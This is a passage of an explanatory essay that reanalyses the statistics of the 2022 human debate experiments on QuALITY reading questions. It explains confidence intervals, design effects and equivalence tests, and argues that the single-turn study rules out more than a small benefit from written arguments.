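# The 2022 Human Debate Null Results: What Their Data Could and Could Not Rule Out

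## The debate experiments and how to read a result of no effect

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two parties argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers study it because people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. In 2022 a group centred on New York University published two experiments in which human judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions, sometimes with written arguments for each answer and sometimes without. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), each side wrote one argument. The second, published later that year, added a round of replies. Neither experiment showed that the arguments made judges more accurate.

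That finding could mean that written arguments do little to help a judge, or that they help a good deal but the experiment was too small or its answers too noisy to show it. A "not significant" result is consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, a reader has to know how large a benefit the data still allow, which a reader can calculate with a few standard tools.

### Debate as oversight

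*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Human feedback can train a system to do things people cannot do themselves, as long as they can recognise a good result. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. Debate is meant for tasks where people cannot recognise a good answer either. Two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent wins and the other loses.

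Suppose two agents are debating where a traveller should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a claim simple enough to settle, rather than survey everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

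The proposal depends on the hypothesis that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can do only quick calculations can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a short proof, by checking answers directly. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, they can handle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. In the original argument, the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that reduce this to a polynomial number.

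These are theorems about idealised judges. Irving and colleagues said that whether people judge well enough is an empirical question. They worried that a judge might cling to a prior belief whatever the other side argued, or might fail to follow the debate. This was hard to test in 2018 because the debaters were supposed to be more capable than the judge, and existing systems mostly were not. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters more information rather than relying on greater ability. The experimenter gives them a source that the judge cannot see and limits how much of it they can reveal.

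"AI Safety via Debate" first tested the method without human participants. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels. When the two opponents chose the six pixels, each having committed in advance to a digit, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. The experiments with human judges keep the same structure but replace the image with a story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. This is an imperfect stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability, because the judge could catch up with the debaters by reading the story.

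### QuALITY and the two-option question

The stories come from the QuALITY dataset. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read passages and write multiple-choice questions about them. The passages average a little over 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain texts. For each passage, two writers wrote ten questions each. After checks for ambiguity, 6,737 questions on 381 passages remained, or about 18 per passage (own arithmetic).

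Pang and colleagues tested which questions a reader could answer by skimming. For each question, they gave five other people 40 seconds with the passage and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most of the five got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which holds about half of the total. These questions can still be answered from the full text. When three new readers per question had the whole passage and no time limit, their majority vote was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the HARD subset.

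Each original question has four options. The debate experiments keep two, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers, so a judge who guesses scores 50%. The questions are about fiction, so general knowledge is almost no help in answering them. In a later study with a positive result, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for their probabilities before any argument began, and in 91% of debates the judge started between 45% and 55%.

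The 50% floor can also make effects look smaller than they are. Suppose, as a simplification, that a judge either knows the answer or flips a coin. If the judge knows a share k of the answers, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, or (1 + k)/2. A 5-point rise in accuracy then means that the judge knows the answers to an extra 10% of the questions (own arithmetic).

### The standard error and the interval

The effect of the arguments is the difference in accuracy between two conditions, in percentage points. If the experimenters repeated the whole study with new judges and questions, they would get a somewhat different number, and the standard error measures how much it would typically move. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for tests of AI models, and they carry over unchanged to human answers. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ independent answers, with accuracies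 p₁ and p₂:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The worked examples from here on use invented figures. Suppose judges get 70% of 400 answers right without arguments and 72% of 400 right with them. The standard error of the difference is √(0.21/400 + 0.2016/400), or 3.2 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is the observed effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 2 ± 6.3, or −4.3 to +8.3 points. "Not significant at the 5% level" means only that this interval includes zero. A test at the same level would not have rejected any other value in the interval either. The data are compatible with arguments making judges 4 points worse or 8 points better, though values near the middle of the interval fit better than values near its edges.

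If the same questions appear in both conditions, the analyst can do better. A hard question pulls accuracy down on both sides, and that shared part cancels in the difference. Miller's formula for such paired data subtracts a term for the correlation r between the two sets of scores:

SE = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 r SE₁ SE₂ )

With 400 questions, each answered once per condition, and r = 0.3, the standard error in the example falls from 3.2 to 2.7 points.

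### Answers that come in groups

Both versions of the formula assume that each answer (or each pair) is a fresh draw. In these experiments one judge answers many questions and one story supplies many questions. Ten answers from one careless judge hold less information than one answer each from ten judges. The standard correction, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits to Kish's work of 1965 on survey sampling, is the design effect:

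design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per group, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if answers from the same group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 if all answers within each group are the same. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard error. In the running example, suppose each judge gives 10 answers, all in one condition, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.4 points, and the interval widens to between −6.7 and +10.7. The 400 answers per condition carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

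The size of the correction varies widely in practice. Miller compared standard errors with and without it for AI models on two reading-comprehension sets whose questions share passages. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP but only 1.10 times on RACE-H. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3 and 1.2 (own arithmetic). Qiu found a similar spread in other kinds of test, with an ICC of 0.74 for maths problems that were variants of one template and about 0.03 for programming tasks from one code repository. These figures are for AI models, so they do not give the ICC for human judges on QuALITY. But given how much they vary, analysts should try several values, rather than guess one, when a study does not report enough to estimate the ICC.

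Qiu also checked the formula against observed spread. Scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The formula predicted the direction and rough size of this increase but underestimated it by as much as 21%, because it ignores the fact that the real samples came from a small pool. Another result is more relevant to studies with few judges, because it shows that estimating the correction from the sample itself works poorly when there are few groups. With 10 templates, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time.

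### Judges and questions are both samples

Debate experiments are meant to support claims about judges and questions in general, so the analysis has to treat both the judges and the few dozen stories as samples. Clark raised this issue in 1973 for experiments on language, where psychologists tested many people on one short list of words and then generalised to all words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that analyses which ignore either source of variation carry "substantial biases". They recommended mixed models, which are regressions that give each participant and each item its own random shift. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, analyses that ignored one source of variation produced false positives at a rate that, in extreme cases, was at least ten times the intended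 one.

A rough decomposition shows why. Take a balanced experiment in which every judge and every question appears in both conditions. General skill and general difficulty then cancel, but arguments may still help some judges more than others, and some questions more than others:

SE² ≈ (spread of the effect across judges)² / number of judges + (spread across questions)² / number of questions + remaining noise

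Only the last term shrinks as the total number of answers grows. Suppose the true effect varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the study has 10 judges. The first term alone then gives a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points, so the margin of error is at least 6 points either way, no matter how many questions are added.

An analyst may deliberately choose the narrower target. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of guidance that the US standards institute released in February 2026, separates accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two systems can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. Both quantities are legitimate, but "debate does not help people answer hard questions" is a claim about the population, so it needs the wider interval.

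### What a design could have found

Before collecting any data, an experimenter can ask how large a true effect would have to be for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. This is the minimum detectable effect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, Miller's formula reduces to:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that size, only half of all estimates would be significant. If it were another 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% would be. In the running example, this makes the minimum detectable effect 9.0 points if the answers are independent and 12.4 points with the design effect of 1.9. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, an experimenter would need about 1,250 independent answers in each condition, or nearly 2,400 with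 that design effect.

Studies often fall short of such numbers. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language test sets were too small to reliably detect the improvements papers claimed on them.

### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the assumption could still be false. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to start by assuming the effect is large enough to matter, then show that the data contradict this. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains how, following a method that Schuirmann published in 1987.

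The analyst first fixes a smallest effect of interest, Δ: the benefit below which the method would not be worth using. This has to happen before anyone looks at the results, since otherwise it is always possible to pick a Δ just outside the interval. The starting assumption is now that the true effect is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and the analyst tries to reject it with two one-sided tests, one against a benefit of Δ or more and one against a harm of Δ or more. If both reject at the 5% level, the effect counts as practically equivalent to zero. There is a shortcut that gives the same verdict:

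equivalence at the 5% level ⇔ the 90% interval (effect ± 1.645 × SE) lies wholly between −Δ and +Δ

The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests is run at the 5% level. In the running example, with independent answers, it goes from −3.3 to +7.3 points. With Δ set at 5 points, the study fails the equivalence test because the upper end of the interval is above 5. The study also failed to show a difference, so it is inconclusive, which readers can't tell from "not significant" alone. For debate, the upper end matters most, because a method that makes judges worse is no more useful than one that does nothing.

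Two hypothetical studies show how much null results can differ. Each compares judges' answers with and without arguments and treats those answers as independent.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per condition | 3,000 | 60 |
| Accuracy without arguments | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy with arguments | 71% | 75% |
| Effect | +1 point | +5 points |
| Standard error | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| p-value | 0.40 | 0.54 |
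| 95% interval | −1.3 to +3.3 | −11.0 to +21.0 |
| 90% interval | −0.9 to +2.9 | −8.4 to +18.4 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 3.3 | 22.8 |

Both teams could accurately report that arguments produced no significant improvement. Study A excludes a 5-point benefit and passes the equivalence test at Δ = 5. Study B does not exclude a 15-point benefit or a 10-point harm, and its best estimate is that arguments help by 5 points. Someone who believed in a 10-point benefit should give up that belief after Study A but has almost no reason to after Study B.

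Study A's precision, though, depends on its answers being independent. If 100 judges had each given 30 answers per condition, with different judges in the two conditions, an ICC of just 0.07 would mean a design effect of 3.0, and the upper end of the 95% interval would rise back to 5 points. Study B's interval is already wide but probably still too narrow, because the formulas use a normal approximation that gets worse in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that this approximation usually gives error bars that are too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

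### Why power calculated afterwards does not help

Hoenig and Heisey showed that a study's "observed power" cannot help show that a null result means there is no effect. Observed power is the chance of a significant result if the true effect were exactly the one observed. Many researchers compute it after a null result, reasoning that high power without significance is evidence for no effect. Hoenig and Heisey counted 19 journals with articles recommending some form of power calculation after the experiment.

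Observed power only restates the p-value, because once the test and its significance level are fixed, each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. A result that just reaches significance has an observed power of about 50%, and for ordinary tests of this kind a non-significant result always has less. A null result therefore never has high observed power. In the invented studies above, observed power is 14% for A and 9% for B. Both studies look very weak by that measure, even though A estimates the effect to within a few points.

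Observed power also ranks null results in the wrong order. Of two non-significant studies, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value. By the usual standard, a lower p-value is more evidence against "no effect", but under the power argument, the same result would count as more evidence for it.

Hoenig and Heisey also criticize using the minimum detectable effect after a study as a ceiling on the true effect. In one of their examples the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, so the 95% interval goes from −0.01 to 4.01 and the result just misses significance. The interval includes 4, so the result doesn't rule out a true effect of that size, even though the test had a 97% chance of detecting one. The minimum detectable effect can also be too high a ceiling. If Study B had found 65% with arguments instead of 75%, the upper end of its interval would have dropped from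 21 points to about 12, but its minimum detectable effect would have stayed near 23 because it doesn't depend on the direction of the result.

Some statisticians think the warnings about observed power have since spread too far. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites work cautioning against applying them to every power analysis run after data collection. That seems right, as long as readers don't confuse what an experiment could detect with what its data ruled out. The minimum detectable effect, calculated from the sample size and a plausible design effect, describes what the experiment could reliably detect, and it is a fair way to judge the design even years later. The confidence interval shows which benefits the data excluded.

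## The single-turn study: a large sample and a narrow interval

The single-turn experiment collected thousands of judgments in each condition, so its null result is much closer to the invented Study A than to Study B. Parrish and colleagues did not report overall accuracy for any condition, or a confidence interval or significance test for the main comparison, but their appendices contain enough information to reconstruct these figures approximately.

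### Writing the arguments

People, not AI systems, wrote the arguments. Parrish and colleagues invited 26 of 112 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork to a paid trial, in which each read a story and wrote ten arguments about it. Two of the researchers rated the arguments, and the team hired the 14 best writers.

For each question, a writer saw two answer options and argued for an assigned one. The argument was limited to 500 characters, or roughly 85 words, and came with one to three snippets, short verbatim extracts from the story. Nobody told the writers which option was correct, but they had read the whole story and could often tell. They earned $18 per passage, plus a bonus each time a judge chose their option. The bonus was 10 cents if the option was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

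In one published example, the question is what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The correct option is that he didn't expect people in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong option is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong option quoted a line in which Si would have preferred something more tangible than a watch, and argued that Si didn't care about prestige. The quotation is real, and a judge who hasn't read the story would struggle to see why it doesn't answer the question.

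The researchers used a wrong option only if at least three of five hurried readers had picked it or more than half of the people who had read the full story had named it the best distractor. They dropped questions with no such option.

### Judging in 90 seconds

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 400 people who took a short reading test, 249 scored above 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. Judges could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. Starting the clock revealed only the passage in condition P, the passage and the snippets for both options in PS, and the passage, snippets and arguments in PSA. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the passage.

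When the 90 seconds ran out, the material disappeared and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. A missing answer counted as wrong. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right.

Nine different judges answered each question, three in each condition. Over three rounds, the judges moved through the conditions in a random, counterbalanced order, so differences in skill between judges should not consistently favour one condition.

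About a tenth of the tasks were catch trials, which an attentive judge should get right. In P, these were questions answerable with a quick text search. In PS and PSA, the researchers attached snippets or arguments from a different question to the wrong option. They removed the 6.2% of judges who fell below 60% after at least five catch trials in a condition. Among judges with at least five, the median score was 88.9%. These scores show that most judges were trying, but they can't be used to compare P with PSA because the catch trials differed between conditions.

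### How many judgments there were

The public release contains 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, which at two arguments per question makes 1,472 questions. Three judges per question gives 4,416 judgments per condition, or about 23 per judge if all 194 judges did equal shares (own arithmetic). The actual shares were unequal, as only 102 judges completed at least ten tasks in every condition.

These counts come from Parrish and colleagues' description of their data release, not from a count of the records. They say the arguments and the judges' answers are in the repository nyu-mll/single_turn_debate. An analyst could use those answers to estimate several quantities that have to be assumed below.

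The experiment was probably larger than the released data, which leaves out passages from QuALITY's test set because Pang and colleagues keep the answers to that set private. The test set contains 116 of QuALITY's 381 articles. If the debate study drew passages in the same proportion, it used about 161 passages, with about 2,100 questions and 6,400 judgments per condition (own arithmetic). That is feasible, because fourteen writers with up to 26 passages each could cover at most 182 passages, assuming each passage needed two writers.

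The calculations below use the smaller figure of 4,416. If the reported accuracies also cover the withheld passages, the intervals should be about 17% narrower than those given here.

### Accuracy in the three conditions

The main results appear in a bar chart of how many of the three judges answered each question correctly. The chart has no printed values, but Parrish and colleagues report that judges did best in PS and worst in P, whether counting a question as solved required two correct judges or all three. From this they concluded that the arguments had "no clear effect".

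Percentages appear only in an appendix table, which splits accuracy by how the wrong option qualified. They very likely come from the 194 main judges rather than a separate group of pilot judges, though the appendix doesn't specify which. The pilot results have their own appendix, and the main text describes them as separate from the main results. The percentages also put the three conditions in the same order as the main chart, and they match another chart, of the main judges' accuracy over time, whose axis runs from about 66% to 74%.

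The overall figure for each condition depends on how the three kinds of question are weighted. In about half of the questions, the wrong option had qualified in both ways. How the other half divided between the other two kinds is unknown, so the last row below is based on an assumed even split.

| How the wrong option qualified | P (%) | PS (%) | PSA (%) | PSA minus PS | PSA minus P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
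| Both ways | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 | −1.6 | +3.7 |
| Tempted hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Best distractor for full readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 | −4.6 | +5.2 |
| Weighted average (own arithmetic) | 67.18 | 73.23 | 70.58 | −2.65 | +3.40 |

The last row has a second decimal only so readers can follow the later steps. The uneven split matters more than the rounding. The two differences would be −2.2 and +2.4 if all the remaining questions belonged to the second row, and −3.1 and about +4.5 if they all belonged to the third.

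A ceiling on accuracy can't explain why the arguments failed to help, because readers with the whole passage and no time limit do far better than these judges did. Under the earlier simplification that judges either know the answer or guess, they knew about 34% of the answers in P, 46% in PS and 41% in PSA (own arithmetic).

### Arguments on top of snippets

The comparison of PSA with PS isolates the arguments, since both groups had the passage and the snippets. Treating all judgments as independent, the standard error is:

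SE = √( 0.7323 × 0.2677/4,416 + 0.7058 × 0.2942/4,416 ) = 0.0096, or 0.96 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a half-width of 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to −0.8. A design effect of 2 multiplies the half-width by √2, to 2.7 points, and the interval runs from −5.3 to 0.0. The table repeats the calculation for all three pairs of conditions and adds a design effect of 4 as a pessimistic case. All of its figures are this report's own calculations, based on 4,416 judgments per condition and the weighted accuracies above.

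| Comparison | Estimate | Independent judgments | Design effect 2 | Design effect 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA minus PS | −2.65 | −4.5 to −0.8 | −5.3 to 0.0 | −6.4 to +1.1 |
| PSA minus P | +3.40 | +1.5 to +5.3 | +0.7 to +6.1 | −0.5 to +7.3 |
| PS minus P | +6.05 | +4.1 to +8.0 | +3.4 to +8.7 | +2.2 to +9.9 |

Even in the pessimistic case, the upper end of the interval for the arguments' benefit is only about 1 point. It rises to about 1.6 if the unknown split of questions favours the arguments as much as possible. So the study appears to exclude a benefit of more than 1 or 2 points from adding arguments to snippets. This is a much stronger finding than "not significant", and it comes partly from the large sample and partly from the negative estimate.

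The design could also have detected a modest benefit. Its minimum detectable effect was about 2.7 points if judgments were independent and 3.8 with a design effect of 2, so the study would probably have detected a 5-point benefit from arguments.

If the judgments were independent, the interval would lie below zero, and the drop in judges' accuracy with arguments would be statistically significant. With a design effect of 2, which corrects for dependence between judgments, the interval just reaches zero. Because the result is so sensitive to this correction, "no clear effect" seems a fair description, although the data fit a small harm better than any benefit.

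### Arguments and snippets together

Judges who received both arguments and snippets did better than judges who had only the passage. The differences for the three kinds of question were 1.0, 3.7 and 5.2 points, and the weighted estimate is 3.4. The interval excludes zero at a design effect of 2 but not at 4, so this benefit is likely but less certain than the absence of a benefit from arguments alone. At a design effect of 2, the data are also compatible with a fairly large gain, such as 6 points.

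Parrish and colleagues write in their introduction that the explanations do not improve accuracy "compared to baseline conditions without those explanations". For P, this is true only in the sense that the improvement probably came from the snippets. Snippets alone raised accuracy by about 6 points, and adding the explanations seems to have reduced that gain. Readers who count the quotations as part of a debate would conclude from the same numbers that debate helped slightly compared with unaided reading. This difference matters when comparing the study with later ones that chose other baselines.

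No group saw arguments without snippets, so we can't tell from this experiment whether arguments would have helped a judge who had nothing else pointing to the relevant parts of the story. An argument may mostly direct the judge to evidence that a snippet already supplies.

The gain from snippets is also the best reason to trust the null result for arguments. If the judges had been careless, or the questions impossible to answer in 90 seconds, accuracy would have been about the same in every condition. But the same judges, with the same questions and time limit, did better when they had snippets, even after the pessimistic correction.

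### What repeated questions and judges do to the interval

A design effect of 2 is an assumption, and the structure of the experiment pushes the true figure in both directions.

Repeated questions need not widen the interval, because the same questions appear in both conditions. Suppose the three answers to a question in each condition have an intraclass correlation of 0.2. The design effect from repetition is then 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 in each condition, which increases the half-width for PSA against PS from 1.9 to 2.2 points if the pairing is ignored. If each question is exactly as hard in PS as in PSA, its average scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.43. The paired formula then gives a half-width of 1.7 points, slightly below the 1.9 for independent judgments (own arithmetic).

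Arguments presumably change the difficulty of some questions, which weakens this cancellation. When difficulties in the two conditions correlate at about two-thirds, the gain from pairing offsets the loss from repetition, and the simple formula gives the right interval. At lower correlations, the formula's interval is a little too narrow.

Judges are the larger worry, because arguments may help some of them and mislead others. Suppose the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a wide spread for an average effect near zero. With 194 judges, this adds 15/√194, or 1.1 points, to the standard error as described earlier, and the half-width becomes 2.8 points. If half of the judges made nearly all the judgments, it becomes 3.5. Adding a spread of 10 points across the 112 stories to the 2.8-point case gives 3.4. All three are below the 3.7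 points that correspond to a design effect of 4 (own arithmetic).

The appendix gives one clue about how much judges differed. Parrish and colleagues correlated each judge's accuracy between conditions and found 0.43 for P and PSA, 0.30 for P and PS, and 0.15 for PS and PSA. The last figure could mean that judges reacted differently to the arguments. It could equally be noise, since one person's accuracy estimated from 23 answers has a standard error of about 9 points (own arithmetic). The released answers could help to separate these explanations, and a mixed model would replace the assumed design effects.

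If the appendix table turned out to describe the pilot judges, the conclusion would hardly change. There were five pilot judges per question but only 55 in total. With the same 15-point spread between judges, the upper end of the interval for PSA against PS would be about 1.6 points (own arithmetic, using the released number of questions).

### Judges who ignored the arguments

Some judges ignored the arguments. Parrish and colleagues sent a paid survey to the 102 judges who had done at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 replied. Of those, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave answers that fit neither description.

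An average over all judges understates the effect of the arguments on those who read them, but the correction is small. If 23% of judges ignored the arguments and so got no effect from them, the effect on the rest is the average divided by 0.77. The upper end of the interval at a design effect of 4 then rises from 1.1 to 1.4 points, or to 2.0 if the 19 unclear replies are also counted as non-users (own arithmetic, assuming that the survey is representative and that users and non-users did equal amounts of work). The correction also can't turn a negative estimate into a positive one.

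Judges who reported reading the arguments were not significantly more accurate in PSA than those who reported ignoring them. This null result is much weaker than the study's main one. If judges' accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 51 people with 21 gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way (own arithmetic). The judges also chose for themselves whether to read the arguments, so even a clear difference might have reflected existing differences between the two groups rather than the effect of reading.

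Ignoring the arguments was reasonable in this experiment. One of the two arguments always defended a wrong answer, and the bonuses paid writers five times as much for a successful deception as for a successful honest argument. Parrish and colleagues describe the judges' mistrust as logical and perhaps desirable, but they had not intended it to make judges discard the arguments entirely. Whether users react this way might matter a great deal in a real application. The average over all judges, including the mistrustful ones, is then more useful, because it measures the effect of offering arguments, whether or not people read them.

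The arguments did influence which answers judges chose. In PSA, every ten extra words in an argument were associated with a rise of about 1.2 points in how often judges picked its option, compared with how often judges in P picked the same option. Each additional snippet was associated with a rise of 4.2 points in PSA and 2.8 in PS. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so a preference for longer arguments changed judges' choices without making them more accurate. The average effect on accuracy can be near zero even when many answers change, some for the better and some for the worse.

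### Whether 90 seconds was enough

Reading the arguments took time that judges could have spent on the story. Two arguments of the maximum length total about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at 250 words a minute (own arithmetic). But the median judge finished in 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds without them. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them or spent less time checking the passage. In P, where nothing pointed judges to the right place, the median was 69 seconds.

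The evidence on longer time limits comes from the pilot, which ran while the writers were still working and was used to set their bonuses. Parrish and colleagues started with a 60-second limit. Several people complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, so half of the questions in the second round had a 90-second limit, and the third round used limits of 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy barely changed with the extra time, and the gains were largest in P, where there were no arguments to read.

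These pilot results weaken the explanation that judges were a few seconds short, but they provide little evidence about judges with ample time. The 60-second and 120-second limits never ran in the same round, so comparing them mixes the effect of time with that of practice, and the pilot has no printed percentages from which to compute an interval. All three limits are also very short compared with the roughly 20 minutes that someone reading at the same speed would need for a 5,000-word story. The narrow interval for PSA against PS applies to hurried judges, and a larger sample of them would not extend it to judges with ample time.

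Experience did not make the arguments more useful either. Among judges who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about 4 points over time, and the gain was similar in all three conditions. If judges had been learning to tell honest arguments from deceptive ones, their accuracy should have risen faster in PSA than in the other two conditions.

### The title and the caution

The title, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, reads as a general claim, but in the abstract Parrish and colleagues write only that they "do not find" an improvement from explanations "in our set-up". They limit the claim further in the discussion, writing that the study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up".

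This precise result can still be weak evidence about other conditions, because the interval measures only the uncertainty about the average effect under the conditions of the experiment. For those conditions, the title if anything understates the finding. When crowdworkers have 90 seconds, the full passage and well-chosen snippets, the data make it unlikely that short written arguments help enough to matter.

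The caution is right on the second point because, as the researchers explain, the two writers worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. The case for debate rests on the idea that an opponent can expose a lie, and in this experiment no opponent had the chance to. A judge who met a misleading quotation had to find the flaw alone, under a time limit. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to be helpful, and left that for later work.

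Summaries of the study have tended to drop its qualifications. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, the 2022 follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, added a round of replies. It describes the earlier results as "mostly null" but also states in its abstract that a single turn of arguments "in this format is not helpful to humans". They treated the benefit of snippets as established and left out the passage-only condition, so the second study did not repeat the comparison in which judges with arguments came out ahead.

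*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both 2022 experiments in support of the view that debate loses some of its advantage over consultancy when judges can see the source text. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who has to defend the correct answer half of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The single-turn study had no consultancy condition and never hid the passage, so it can't show such a loss by itself. Its results do fit Elasky and colleagues' explanation that part of debate's benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of claims. Judges did better when they were shown where to look in the story, but adding arguments about what to conclude from it didn't help them further.

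## The two-turn study: few judges and an unreported number of questions

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported a second experiment, in which writers replied to the arguments from the single-turn study. Judges were again no more accurate with arguments than without them. Bowman, one of the researchers, called it a "quick follow-up study" in a comment on his post about the first result, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022). The judges were better chosen and had more time, but there were far fewer of them. The main analysis seems to have included only 13, and the researchers did not report how many questions those judges answered. The width of the confidence interval therefore depends on assumptions about both the judges and the questions.

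### Writing the replies

The team reused questions, arguments and snippets from the single-turn study and hired new writers through Upwork (10 according to the main text, 12 according to the appendix). For each question, a writer saw the arguments for both options and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, adding snippets if they wished. Writers defending the correct option earned a bonus of 20 cents for each pilot judge who chose it, while those defending the wrong option earned 75 cents for each pilot judge who chose it or abstained.

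One published example is a question about an alien ship's main concern. The correct option is delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer arguing against the correct option called the argument for it deceptive and said that the ship's masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues". The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship saying that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers. This honest reply gave the judge a specific reason to doubt the false claim, as debate is supposed to do.

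In four randomly chosen passages, the researchers judged that 90% of counter-arguments for correct options and 85% of those for wrong options clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. They rated the quality of these counter-arguments at an average of 7.9 and 7.1 out of 10, respectively. Poor execution is therefore unlikely to explain the null result. But the exchange stopped after one reply, so nobody could challenge a misleading counter-argument. Michael and colleagues later suggested that debaters who always expect another round have more reason to avoid lying.

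### Choosing the judges

The judges also came from Upwork rather than Mechanical Turk. Of 144 applicants, the researchers rated 56 as strong and hired 32, preferring people who had worked as teachers, writers or lawyers. In a pilot, these 32 judged each question three times. They judged first from the snippets, with or without arguments, and again after the counter-arguments, both times with no time limit and no access to the passage. They then had up to 5 minutes with the passage before the third judgment. The 16 who did best on the third judgment went on to the main experiment.

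In the main experiment, judges made two judgments per question, each with a 5-minute limit, and could consult the passage throughout. In PS they saw snippets, and in PSA they also saw arguments, followed by counter-arguments before the second judgment. The researchers based the time limit on how long the 16 selected judges had taken in the pilot. Three-quarters of their first judgments took 101 seconds or less, and three-quarters of their judgments with the passage took 195 seconds or less. These two times add up to just under 5 minutes. Lack of time is therefore a weaker explanation for this null result than for the single-turn one, although 5 minutes is much less than it takes to read the story.

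In its first two judgments, the pilot also compared arguments and snippets with snippets alone while the passage was hidden, when a judge should need arguments most. Parrish and colleagues reported how long these judgments took, but not how accurate they were.

### Paying judges to abstain

Judges answered on a slider with seven positions: three degrees of confidence on each side and abstention in the middle. Under the first payment scheme, called "simple", abstaining earned 15 cents. A fully confident answer earned 60 cents if correct and lost 60 cents if wrong, while a slightly confident one earned 30 cents or lost 5. The researchers say this rewards abstaining below 60% certainty, though the bonus amounts put the break-even point at about 57% (own arithmetic).

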